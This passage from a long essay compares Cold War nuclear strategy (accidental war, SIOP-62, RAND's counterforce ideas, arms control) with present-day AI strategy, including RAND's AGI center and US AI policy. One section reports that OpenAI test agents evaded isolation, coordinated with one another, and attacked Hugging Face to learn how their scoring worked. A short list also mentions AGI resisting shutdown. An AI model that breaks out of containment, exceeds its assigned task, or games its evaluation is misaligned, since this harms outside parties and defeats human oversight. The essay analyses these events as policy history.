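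The absence of nuclear war is evidence against a very high risk of accidental war. If accidents had carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance of avoiding one for forty years would have been only 13 percent. At 1 percent a year it would have been 67 percent, and at 0.1 percent, 96 percent. Forty years without nuclear war is too little evidence to distinguish between the last two rates, though one is ten times the other. Sagan's close calls show how failures can combine, which is useful to anyone designing safeguards, but they don't establish the annual risk either.

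### Risk that nobody can see

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" works only if the danger is partly outside the leaders' control, as it is with accidents. But the opponent also has to notice the danger. The shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba put pressure on both leaders because they heard about it within hours. Kennedy never learned how close the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 may have come to firing a nuclear torpedo, so that incident put no pressure on him.

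In the earlier example of brinkmanship, the two states ran a total risk of about 17 percent over three rounds before the challenger yielded. If unnoticed accidents add another 5 percent in each round, the total rises to about 29 percent, but the challenger yields no sooner because it responds only to the risk it can see. A leader who raises the alert level to look resolute therefore also takes on risk that brings no bargaining advantage.

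### The break-in at Hugging Face

Governments and AI labs are made up of offices with their own schedules, budgets and rivals. In a lab, one team may train a model while another tests it and a third monitors the network at night. Papers on AI strategy often treat these organizations as single actors, as when "China" accelerates or "the leading lab" chooses how much to spend on safety.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They still tried to get a passing score, and seem to have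 attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

Model I explains little here, since OpenAI had nothing to gain from attacking Hugging Face, but OpenAI's routines explain more. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and on-call staff then decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In some training runs, OpenAI had rewarded agents that got results by exploiting their surroundings. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that autonomous agents had attacked it, OpenAI asked it about the attack. OpenAI realized only on July 20 that the agents were its own, according to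 Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

The missed warnings at OpenAI resemble those of September 1962, when somebody in the organization had information that the people making the decision lacked. But Allison's account of that month also suggests caution in judging OpenAI. The CIA's file of reports about missiles in Cuba was already five inches thick for 1959, before the Soviets had sent Cuba any weapons. Warnings are easier to recognize afterward, and an outsider would need to know how many other alarms OpenAI's staff had rightly dismissed.

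The published evidence is limited. METR did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, so that account comes from the company's own report. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Neither source shows whether anyone at OpenAI argued for stopping the test, so a Model III explanation would be guesswork. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

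Allison thought the best guide to what an organization will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. That rule would have helped OpenAI, because its agents had been reaching the internet without permission for weeks. But Allison's organizations could do only what they had rehearsed, like the missile crews with their forest nets. The agents improvised by dividing up the work, giving one another assignments and developing conventions for vetoing or halting a plan, so a list of approved procedures would not have shown what they could do.

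### What changes for strategy

In the RAND paper that measures success in AI by gains minus losses, Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a permanent condition. Companies are putting fast, unpredictable agents into systems that were already complex and tightly connected. In a survey he cites, only one in five companies using AI had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents. Perrow's theory supports predicting accidents but gives neither their frequency nor their severity, so Jackson works with scenarios.

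In one of them, AI is worth slightly more than the damage it does, and the runner-up in the race has costs 5 percent lower than the winner's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings each country 100 a year and accidents cost the winner 90. The winner gains 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5. If the runner-up starts three years late, it overtakes the winner in total gains after a little less than ten years. But if accidents cost the winner only 10 a year, catching up takes more than five centuries. Jackson's conclusion therefore depends on accidents consuming most of the benefit. It also depends on the winner not using its head start to gain a lasting advantage, though many advocates of racing expect the winner to do so.

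Accidents also weaken agreements that rely on automatic punishment. In the RAND race model, two countries keep to a slower pace because any violation would end the agreement for good. Suppose each country has a 5 percent chance per round that a company, an agency or an AI system does something that looks like a violation, against its government's wishes. The agreement then has a 36 percent chance of lasting ten rounds. If investigators could show that the government was not responsible in nine out of ten such cases, the chance would rise to about 90 percent. But a government could then pass off real cheating as an accident, so investigators would need access to logs and staff that companies and states prefer to keep private.

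Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead. Beijing would have traced the attack to an American company, whose executives would, for several days, have sincerely but wrongly denied it. A government in that position cannot learn much by asking its rival's leaders what they intended, though most bargaining models treat intentions as the main thing to find out. The same confusion would affect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposed regime of deterrence by sabotage, because the owner of a damaged data center might blame a foreign saboteur for damage its own systems had caused.

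A threat of retaliation could not have deterred the agents themselves. METR found that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. A threat against OpenAI or the United States would have mattered to them only if they cared about either. Threats and penalties can still give a company a reason to supervise its systems better, but they then resemble the regulation of a dangerous industry more than Schelling's bargaining between enemies.

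If accidents are common, some advice from the rational-actor models becomes more important, above all Wohlstetter's and Ellsberg's case for weapons that can survive an attack. Frequent accidents would produce more ambiguous warnings, most of them false, which would make time to investigate more valuable. Protected weapons and dispersed data centers can provide that time, as can a direct line to the engineers on the other side who can find out what their systems are doing.

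## The American nuclear war plan and the influence of civilian theorists

By Allison's rule, the best guide to how the United States would have fought a nuclear war in 1961 is the plan its crews had rehearsed. That plan was SIOP-62, the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, which took effect in April 1961 and combined the nuclear strikes of all the services. If the civilian theorists had determined how the country would fight, the plan should have contained their ideas.

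### What SIOP-62 would have done

Until 1960 each command planned its own strikes, and several sometimes aimed at the same target. The Eisenhower administration then gave the work to a joint staff in Omaha under General Thomas Power, who also led the Strategic Air Command (SAC). The Air Force dominated it. The naval officer Paul Blackburn counted 146 members from the Air Force, 41 from the Navy, 10 from the Army and 3 from the Marines, and every division chief was an Air Force officer. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) finds that they used SAC's familiar methods.

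The targeting policy came from a study by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small secret body described in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*. The subcommittee compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on a mixture of the two, and concluded that the mixture should allow the United States to prevail.

The planners narrowed more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 and grouped them around 1,060 aiming points. These figures come from *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for President Kennedy that September. With enough time to prepare, the United States would have sent 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies. About 1,000 of the bombers and missiles, with 1,685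 weapons, could have left almost at once.

Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives the Joint Chiefs' June 1961 estimate of what the full attack would do. It would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, or about 108 million of 217 million people. (The figures do not match, since 108 million is just under half of 217 million.) It would also kill about 104 million people in China and 2.6 million in Poland, which had Soviet air defense sites. Yet even if the United States struck first, the attack would severely damage only 42 percent of Soviet strategic attack forces.

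Much of the excess came from the high probability of success that planners required. If each weapon has a 60 percent chance of reaching its target, two weapons give an 84 percent chance that at least one arrives, and four give 97 percent. Two would therefore meet the official minimum of 75 percent. For targets that threatened the United States directly, the planners wanted 95 percent, which would require four weapons, and on average 2.4 of them would get through. The planners also counted damage from blast but not from fire or radiation. The National Security Archive found that, by their criteria, a city the size of Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated, needed three 80-kiloton weapons. Eisenhower reportedly said that the plan frightened the devil out of him.

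Kennedy learned that the plan had fourteen options, but they differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. The Joint Chiefs told him the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". He could spare some of the Soviet Union's allies, or in principle order his forces not to attack cities, but only by accepting "grave risks". The plan had no option like the few demonstration shots that Schelling had recommended for the Berlin crisis two months earlier.

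The Joint Chiefs had reasons for this. About 800 of the aiming points were military, and many were close to cities. Fallout would kill many millions of people even if nobody aimed at a city, and Soviet leaders might not notice the restraint. Weapons the United States held back might not survive to be used later. That last point was Wohlstetter's own argument about vulnerable forces, and it meant that the United States could not fight a controlled nuclear war until its weapons were better protected.

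The Omaha staff calculated a great deal, but the plan did not provide for bargaining. It covered only the initial attack, which would have left Soviet leaders with little to lose.

### Sparing the cities

Brodie had seen this problem ten years earlier. While advising the Air Force on targets in 1951, he concluded that bombing Soviet cities would only lead the Soviets to bomb American ones. He thought the United States should spare Soviet cities at first and threaten to destroy them with its remaining weapons, according to American Heritage. His colleagues at RAND developed this into a doctrine they called "counterforce/no-cities". The United States would attack Soviet military forces, especially nuclear weapons ("counterforce"), keep a protected reserve, and spare Soviet cities as long as the Soviets spared American ones.

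William Kaufmann, a political scientist at RAND, briefed McNamara, the new secretary of defense, on the idea in February 1961. SIOP-62 had appalled McNamara, and he wanted alternatives. In May, Ellsberg, then working in the Pentagon, drafted a memo that asked the Joint Chiefs for ways to hold forces in reserve, avoid cities and leave out particular countries.

General Power saw no need for major changes. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records that in July he proposed to keep using the old instructions if no new ones arrived by August 1. The new instructions came on October 30 and included much of what Ellsberg had asked for. They divided the next plan, SIOP-63, into three tasks: destroying nuclear forces, destroying other military forces away from cities, and destroying cities and industry. The planners combined these tasks into five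 options.

RAND's idea had reached the war plan, but the plan remained enormously destructive. The instructions required a 90 percent chance of severe damage to nuclear sites, and significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the hundred largest Soviet and Chinese cities. Burr reports that the planners assigned about eighty weapons to greater Moscow. They doubted that the Soviets would spare American cities in return. They also expected the war to cripple the communications needed for a selective response. This was the more serious objection, because the president could not hold his forces back without a way to reach them.

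McNamara explained the doctrine to NATO ministers in secret in May 1962 and to the public in a June speech at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. In the speech, *The No-Cities Doctrine* (McNamara, 1962), he said that the main aim in a nuclear war "should be the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population." He said this would give an opponent "the strongest imaginable incentive" to spare American cities. But SIOP-63 did not take effect until August 1, so American crews were still under SIOP-62 orders on the day of the speech.

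### The retreat to assured destruction

The speech caused a furor, and McNamara soon played the idea down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's introduction to *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011). Attacking Soviet weapons works best before the Soviets have launched them, so a doctrine of restraint could look like preparation for a first strike. *The Science of Strategy* adds that the announcement gave Moscow another reason to put missiles in Cuba, because it suggested that the United States could locate the Soviet arsenal. This is doubtful because Soviet missile units were already receiving their orders that June.

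Counterforce also had no natural limit. If the United States wanted two warheads for every Soviet missile, 500 new Soviet missiles would require 1,000 more American warheads, and the Air Force could use the doctrine to justify requesting them. The number of large Soviet cities, by contrast, hardly changed from year to year. McNamara therefore began to measure American forces by "assured destruction", the ability to destroy a set share of the Soviet population and industry after absorbing a surprise attack. By 1968 he had set that share at a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of the industry. The Joint Chiefs had estimated in 1961 that the alert force alone could kill 37 percent of the Soviet population, so the new standard gave him a good argument against buying more weapons.

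Assured destruction told McNamara how much to buy. It did not tell the crews what to attack. Declared policy, weapons purchases and the war plan each followed a different course:

| | 1962 | Late 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Declared policy | Attack the enemy's forces and spare its cities | Be able to destroy a fixed share of its people and industry |
| Weapons purchases | Rapid growth in missiles and missile submarines | The number of missile launchers levels off |
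| War plan | One massive attack until August, then five options | Plans that still follow the pattern of SIOP-63 |

In 1962 and the years that followed, the American war plan included both cities as targets and options for attacking military forces first. The speeches alone give the impression that the United States stopped aiming at cities in 1962 and started again a few years later.

The weapons purchases are hard to attribute to either doctrine. Kennedy tripled the rate of building missile submarines and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles, and he continued the build-up after learning that the missile gap favored the United States. Theorists had discussed smaller nuclear options since the 1950s, but Richard Nixon was the first president to ask the Pentagon for them directly, and Burr dates their arrival to the late 1970s and early 1980s.

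### Influence or justification?

Fred Kaplan, who wrote the American Heritage history, gives the strategists the most credit. He says McNamara adopted the ideas of his RAND advisers "completely", at least in the first few years. The best evidence for this is SIOP-63, because one can trace the proposal from RAND to Ellsberg's memo and then to the Joint Chiefs' instructions. But even Kaplan thinks officials shrank from applying the theories in a real crisis when they considered it.

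The historian Bruce Kuklick is more skeptical. He thinks the theories mostly served to justify what officials already wanted and later to excuse what had gone wrong. *Blind Oracles*, a review of his book in Origins, summarizes his case. In the 1950s the Air Force generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they supported requests for more money. Like Ellsberg, Kuklick thinks officials carried their confidence from Cuba to Vietnam, where conditions were completely different. He concludes that the defense intellectuals' knowledge was "no greater than the knowledge that decision makers in earlier times had".

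The reception of RAND's hydrogen bomb study supports him. The damage figures stunned officials in Washington, who liked the idea of using the bomb to stop a Soviet army. Few took in Brodie's main point, that bombing targets inside the Soviet Union no longer made sense. The study helped win support for the weapon but did little to change how the military planned to use it.

Kuklick's explanation fits SIOP-63 less well, because Power didn't want the change. The change did suit McNamara, who wanted more control over the services, so a follower of Kuklick could argue that the theory served his purposes instead. But almost any advice an official accepts will serve some purpose of his, so it is more useful to ask what McNamara would have done without RAND. Some reform was likely anyway, because Eisenhower's science adviser, the Army and the Navy had already criticized the first plan, and a naval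 representative in Omaha wanted a reserve force. RAND's main contribution was a reason to spare cities and keep forces back, which was that the United States could then bargain during the war.

Gavin and another historian, Marc Trachtenberg, offer a political explanation instead. The promise to defend West Germany required striking Soviet forces early, and Gavin adds in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that German leaders wanted a defense that would not lead to their country's immediate destruction. This need existed before McNamara heard of the no-cities doctrine and continued after he abandoned it, so it can explain why military targets dominated SIOP-62 and why American interest in counterforce outlasted his speech.

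The speech was largely about the alliance. McNamara used the doctrine to argue against small national nuclear forces, such as the one France was building. These forces could threaten only cities, so using them would ruin any attempt to fight a controlled war. He called such forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent."

Alliance politics cannot explain everything in the plan, such as the eighty weapons aimed at Moscow, which were more than West Germany needed. Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the Omaha staff from 1961 to 1963, thought SAC wanted to "kill, overkill, overkill" because this added to its prestige and budget. Johnson was a naval officer describing a rival service, and the planners' demand for near certainty would have produced much the same result even if they had not cared about money.

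The political scientist Michael Desch takes a middle position. In *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, he finds that social scientists sometimes influenced nuclear strategy directly, but more often shaped how presidents and their advisers thought about using nuclear weapons in a confrontation. This indirect influence is plausible for Kennedy, who read Schelling's Berlin memo with interest but didn't follow it. It is hard to prove, because historians can trace orders through the files much more easily than they can trace how people came to think as they did.

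### Arms control

The case for the theorists' influence is stronger in arms control. Schelling was among those who had proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and the two governments set one up in 1963, after some messages in the Cuban crisis had taken hours to arrive. The concern about surprise attack in RAND's basing studies also contributed to the airborne alert, which kept some bombers in the air at all times. This protected those bombers from a surprise attack but made accidents more likely, such as the 1968 crash near Thule.

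The most ambitious result was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited defenses against missiles. The theorists argued that such defenses could make a first strike more attractive, although most people assume that a defense makes a country safer and threatens nobody. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one side builds a defense that can stop up to 90 of them. The defense is nearly useless against a full attack, since 910 missiles would get through. But if that side strikes first and destroys 90 percent of its opponent's missiles, the opponent has only 100 left to retaliate with, and the defense can stop all but 10. The opponent will see this and may build more missiles or plan to fire them sooner.

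The political scientist Emanuel Adler described in a 1992 article how this idea spread. A community of American strategists and scientists developed it around 1960, brought it into the Kennedy administration and discussed it with Soviet scientists at international meetings. The community had good access to the administration, whose members received Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* within weeks of the inauguration. Soviet officials at first found the argument against defenses bizarre, but their government signed the treaty. If Adler is right, the theorists helped to change minds in a government that had no reason to want an American theory to be true. That would be much stronger evidence of their influence than McNamara's adoption of a doctrine he found useful.

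Gavin's evidence weakens the case, though, because Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the theory behind the treaty he signed. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, said that crises were caused by "political conditions, not by the arms race as such." Moscow may not have given up much, since few American experts expected the Soviet defense system to work. Still, the two governments needed some form for an agreement, and the theorists had worked out one that leaders could use without believing the theory.

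The United States accepted a treaty based on mutual vulnerability in 1972, but the idea had little influence on its other decisions, and it kept looking for ways to escape that vulnerability. It spent heavily on weapons suited to attacking Soviet forces, including the MX and Trident D-5 missiles. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green found that it had also developed substantial abilities to track submarines and mobile missiles, the weapons that were supposed to guarantee a second strike. Green extended the argument in his book *The Revolution That Failed* (2020).

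The attempt may not have come close to succeeding. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of the 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers of October 1972 would have left 76, in addition to any missiles at sea. But a government that believed in the theory would have had little reason to try. Meanwhile, the Soviets deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe, and could point out that the Americans had called mobile weapons stabilizing. The deployment helped cause the last great crisis of the Cold War, which suggests that the theorists' technical criteria were a poor guide to what would frighten European governments.

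### The war that did not happen

The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the theorists' advice helped, though their defenders can still cite it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the advice helped, and that if it did, it cut the risk of nuclear war over the whole period from 40 percent to 20 percent. The chance of avoiding nuclear war was then 80 percent if the advice helped and 60 percent if it made no difference. Learning that there was no nuclear war should raise the observer's confidence that the advice helped from 50 percent to only about 57 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.4).

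A critic who thinks the theories made war more likely faces the same problem. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, calls this kind of work "Writing the History That Never Happened". He says good historians accept uncertainty and are wary of general lessons, which disappoints policymakers who want to know what worked.

Historians can answer narrower questions much better, such as who drafted an instruction, who resisted it and what the crews would have done differently because of it. The answers show where theorists had influence, but not whether that influence made the world safer.

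### What influence required

Brodie's advice to spare Soviet cities had little effect in 1951, but McNamara adopted a version of it ten years later. The idea was much the same, so something else must explain why it had more influence the second time.

Timing partly explains the civilian theorists' influence. In 1961 a new administration was looking for alternatives just as the military needed instructions for its next war plan, and missile submarines were making a protected reserve more practical. Emergencies can also help theorists gain influence. According to the Stimson Center's *What the Last Century of Efforts to Bridge the Beltway/Ivory Tower Gap* (2023), America's twentieth-century wars regularly began with optimism that social science could be both rigorous and useful to policymakers.

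The theorists also needed a patron. Kaufmann and Ellsberg had McNamara, who could make the Joint Chiefs respond to a memo. But the officers in Omaha still wrote the plan, and they did not share his reasons for changing it. When he stopped promoting the no-cities doctrine, nobody else with comparable authority took it up. The plan kept its new options but also the overkill that had worried him.

Civilian analysts also needed access to the war plan to tell whether it reflected their advice, and the military could withdraw that access. In August 1961 Power learned that civilians had taken part in a Navy war game of SIOP-62. He stopped his own staff's hand-played games, had the information destroyed and asked the Joint Chiefs to halt other commands' games involving SAC. The Joint Chiefs then barred civilian contractors from games of current war plans. After Kennedy's briefing on SIOP-63, the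 chairman of the Joint Chiefs suggested that even the president leave the book of briefing materials in the Chiefs' war room when he was not using it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

Finally, the idea had to meet a need that someone in power already felt. The no-cities doctrine gave Kennedy's administration the choices it wanted and gave McNamara an argument against independent European forces. Assured destruction helped him control the budget. The hotline met a need that the Cuban crisis had made obvious. Brodie's conclusion about strategic bombing, by contrast, would have taken away the main mission of RAND's client.

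These conditions provide a test for claims of influence. Anyone making such a claim should be able to name the official who took up the idea, the decision that was open at the time, and what the people carrying out that decision then did differently. A quotation in a speech is not enough evidence, because the orders in force when McNamara spoke in Ann Arbor did not match the policy he described.

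Meeting the conditions does not make an idea correct. The forecasters of the missile gap met all of them, and they were wrong.

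## RAND's return to AI questions

Since 2022 RAND has tried to regain the kind of influence it had under McNamara, this time on AI.

RAND had worked on AI before. In 1956 Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of RAND, working with Herbert Simon, a consultant there, finished the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of logic. Their later General Problem Solver tackled puzzles by looking for steps that would bring it closer to a goal. RAND also hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant and published his *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the best-known early critique of such work, although Newell and Simon were among its main targets. Dreyfus argued that success on simple problems was misleading researchers, because people rely on context and a sense of what matters that no list of rules could capture.

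### A new president and a new center

Jason Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022. He had led IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he also held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022.

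RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 to study how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. Mitre and Predd didn't wait to find out whether AGI was near. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, they treat it as a "technically credible possibility" because a government that assumed otherwise could find itself "intellectually bankrupt" when it arrived. This is a good reason to study AGI, but it doesn't show how likely AGI is.

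The initiative has since become the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which Joel Predd directs. It is part of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which Jim Mitre heads. The division also has centers on AI security, China and forecasting. The AGI center's researchers develop strategies, plan for crises and try to move arguments about AI beyond definitions. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run "hundreds" of its Day After games, and RAND's *Research and Commentary* listed 75 publications in November 2026.

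One of the center's recent posts warns against relying too heavily on the nuclear precedent. Nuclear strategists had time to adapt, but AGI may not allow that, so the United States and its rivals may have to build the parts of a security system in advance. The warning is reasonable, though time alone did not produce good nuclear plans, since the flawed SIOP-62 came sixteen years after Hiroshima.

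### Five problems

In March 2025 Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI lab announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. He then set out five problems from a paper that he and Predd had written the month before:

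- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to reply in kind.
- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what makes countries powerful, for instance by helping forces that hide against forces that search. The country that adopts it best could then gain more than the country that invents it.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might coach untrained people through the steps of making dangerous weapons, although they would still have to carry those steps out.
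- **Artificial entities.** AGI might act on its own, against its makers' intentions, and resist attempts to turn it off.
- **Instability.** Governments might arm or attack because of what they believe a rival's AGI can do, even if they are wrong.

The analysis company NSI (2025), in its summary of Mitre's remarks, reports his warning that progress on one problem can make another worse. A country that rushes to be the first to build a wonder weapon has less time to check whether it can control the system. Publishing a model's weights would help allies adopt it but would also give nonexperts access to it. Keeping the model secret would prevent nonexperts from getting it but would alarm rival governments.

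Mitre and Predd therefore advise against a strategy tuned to one future. In an invented example, a plan designed for rapid AI progress scores 100 if progress is rapid and 10 if it is slow, while a more flexible plan scores 70 either way. An official should choose the specialized plan only if the chance of rapid progress is above two-thirds. Wohlstetter's team followed the same principle when it recommended a bomber system that did well against both small and large attacks.

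But there may be no flexible plan that comes close to the best option in every possible future. A government that joins a race halfheartedly could provoke its rivals and still come second.

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, use recent history to argue for flexibility. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset a president's foreign policy, although officials could have foreseen many of the forces behind them. Chorev and Predd want officials to debate AI strategies "with humility and caution" and to prepare practical steps early. Their title fits this advice poorly, because a government that assumed the worst would be planning for only one future.

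Mitre offered the five problems as a "rubric" for judging the Pentagon's next defense strategy. An official could use them to notice that a plan ignored one of the problems, such as the one about nonexperts. They would be less useful for dividing a budget, because Mitre neither ranked them nor said how likely each was. The fourth problem has since become less hypothetical. Sixteen months after Mitre described an AGI that might "break out of the box", OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though they were well short of AGI.

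### Keeping humans in charge

A year later, Predd, Baker and colleagues at RAND (2026) looked for something that people who want faster AI and people who fear it could both accept. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, they propose two conditions for humanity to benefit from AI: humans must keep meaningful agency while living alongside AI systems, and competing states must have a security system stable enough to give them time to arrange this.

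In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), co-author Benjamin Boudreaux describes agency as the capacity to "set and pursue every other value that we care about." He expects people could lose it gradually and experience the loss as convenience, until AI had shaped all the options they were choosing from.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend watching the human share of "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. If a committee of nine decides by majority and replaces one human member with an AI system each year, the five humans left after four replacements can still win any vote if they agree. After the fifth replacement, the remaining four can't, although that replacement looked no different from the others. Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to check that they could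 return decisions to humans, which requires keeping people who know how to make those decisions.

Counting how many committee seats humans hold would miss part of Boudreaux's concern. A committee of nine humans would look entirely human even if they always accepted an AI system's recommendation. An organization could test for such deference by having people decide some cases before they see the recommendation.

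Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, highlights its claim that both countries want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed." American ideas about missile defense also reached Moscow through scholars before they were written into a treaty. A university translation is a much smaller step, and the translators say that the views are the RAND authors' own.

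The common ground is also narrow. A state could keep its self-determination while its citizens lost theirs, so Washington and Beijing could agree on the phrase and mean different things by it. Two people who accept both conditions can still disagree about whether to pause AI development.

### From the Air Force to philanthropists

The early RAND got most of its money from the Air Force, and its researchers kept their disagreements with the Air Force private. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal year 2025, including $55.7 million, or about 12 percent, from the Air Force. Contributions brought in $59.2 million, and private companies provided less than $3 million. The Air Force could hurt RAND by withdrawing its funding, but RAND no longer depends on that money to survive.

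The AGI center has different backers. It chooses its own projects and pays for them from RAND's operating income and from gifts. In their report on the prisoner's dilemma, Abraham and colleagues list Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and four other donors. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

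Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023. Open Philanthropy later gave another $6 million to the RAND center that then housed the AGI initiative. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists $2.5 million more in May 2025. Matheny decided how to spend all three gifts. This arrangement protects researchers from donors who want a say in each project, but it gives one person a great deal of control over what RAND studies.

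RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but donors can still affect which questions get attention. Open Philanthropy explained one gift by saying it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work". A foundation that worries about AI will naturally support people who take the danger seriously, and this can shift the balance of published work even if the foundation never changes their reports. The Air Force wanted to buy bombers, so its interest was easier to recognize.

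The donors also have a financial link to the industry. The Washington Examiner reports that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He would no longer profit personally, but his charity would have more to give if it kept the shares and Anthropic grew.

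None of this shows that the research is biased. RAND has published conflicting views on AGI. Abraham and colleagues look for ways to escape a race, while Frelinger and Mueller reject both winning the race and slowing it as aims for their Rideout strategy. The work is also public, so outsiders can check its assumptions, which few people could do with the bomber-base study.

### The 2023 executive order

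On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in writing the order.

The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) later published a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, asking RAND to explain its role. Cruz cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4. He also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it.

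According to Cruz, RAND's spokesperson had said that RAND offered initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, though RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise on request. Both sides agree that RAND helped but disagree about how much. The match with Alstott's testimony suggests a connection, but it does not show whether the ideas came from RAND or the White House, which might have already settled on some of them. If RAND was advising the White House when Alstott testified, senators had good reason to want to know.

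Cruz's letter is less reliable on RAND's connections. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it was not. He also described Matheny as a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, although Matheny had left it in December 2023.

Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) describes a letter from six members of the House science committee, three from each party, to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI safety body that could fund outside researchers. The lawmakers complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not faced enough criticism from subject experts. Philip Green had made much the same complaint about the nuclear strategists. The remedy is open review, which a research institute can adopt without giving up its role as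 an adviser.

### Thresholds and chips

Nobody could measure a model's danger directly, so the order used the amount of computing in its training to decide whether it was powerful enough to report, with a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take about 290 days to reach that threshold. The rule is practical because companies can calculate the total computing before training starts.

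The rule is weak because it measures computing instead of ability. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a model as capable as one that just crossed the threshold in 2023 would need only an eighth as much in 2026, and the rule would not cover it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, he told officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced models. The idea of a computing threshold survived elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and a California law of September 2025 sets a threshold of 10²⁶.

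The restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China have a clearer link to particular people. While in the White House, Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely at the time. The Washington Examiner cites a description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the chip controls. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff and followed all the ethics rules. The first major controls came in October 2022, after Matheny had moved to RAND, so they are better evidence of the influence of AI strategists working in government than of RAND's influence.

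The controls required companies to get licenses to sell their best AI chips to Chinese customers. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but it kept the main controls on China. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese buyers its H200, a more powerful chip than the controls had allowed.

Presidents can take executive action quickly, but their successors can undo it just as quickly. McNamara's no-cities doctrine had the same weakness because it relied on one official's support. RAND's security levels for model weights have depended less on elections, since Google DeepMind could refer to them without presidential action.

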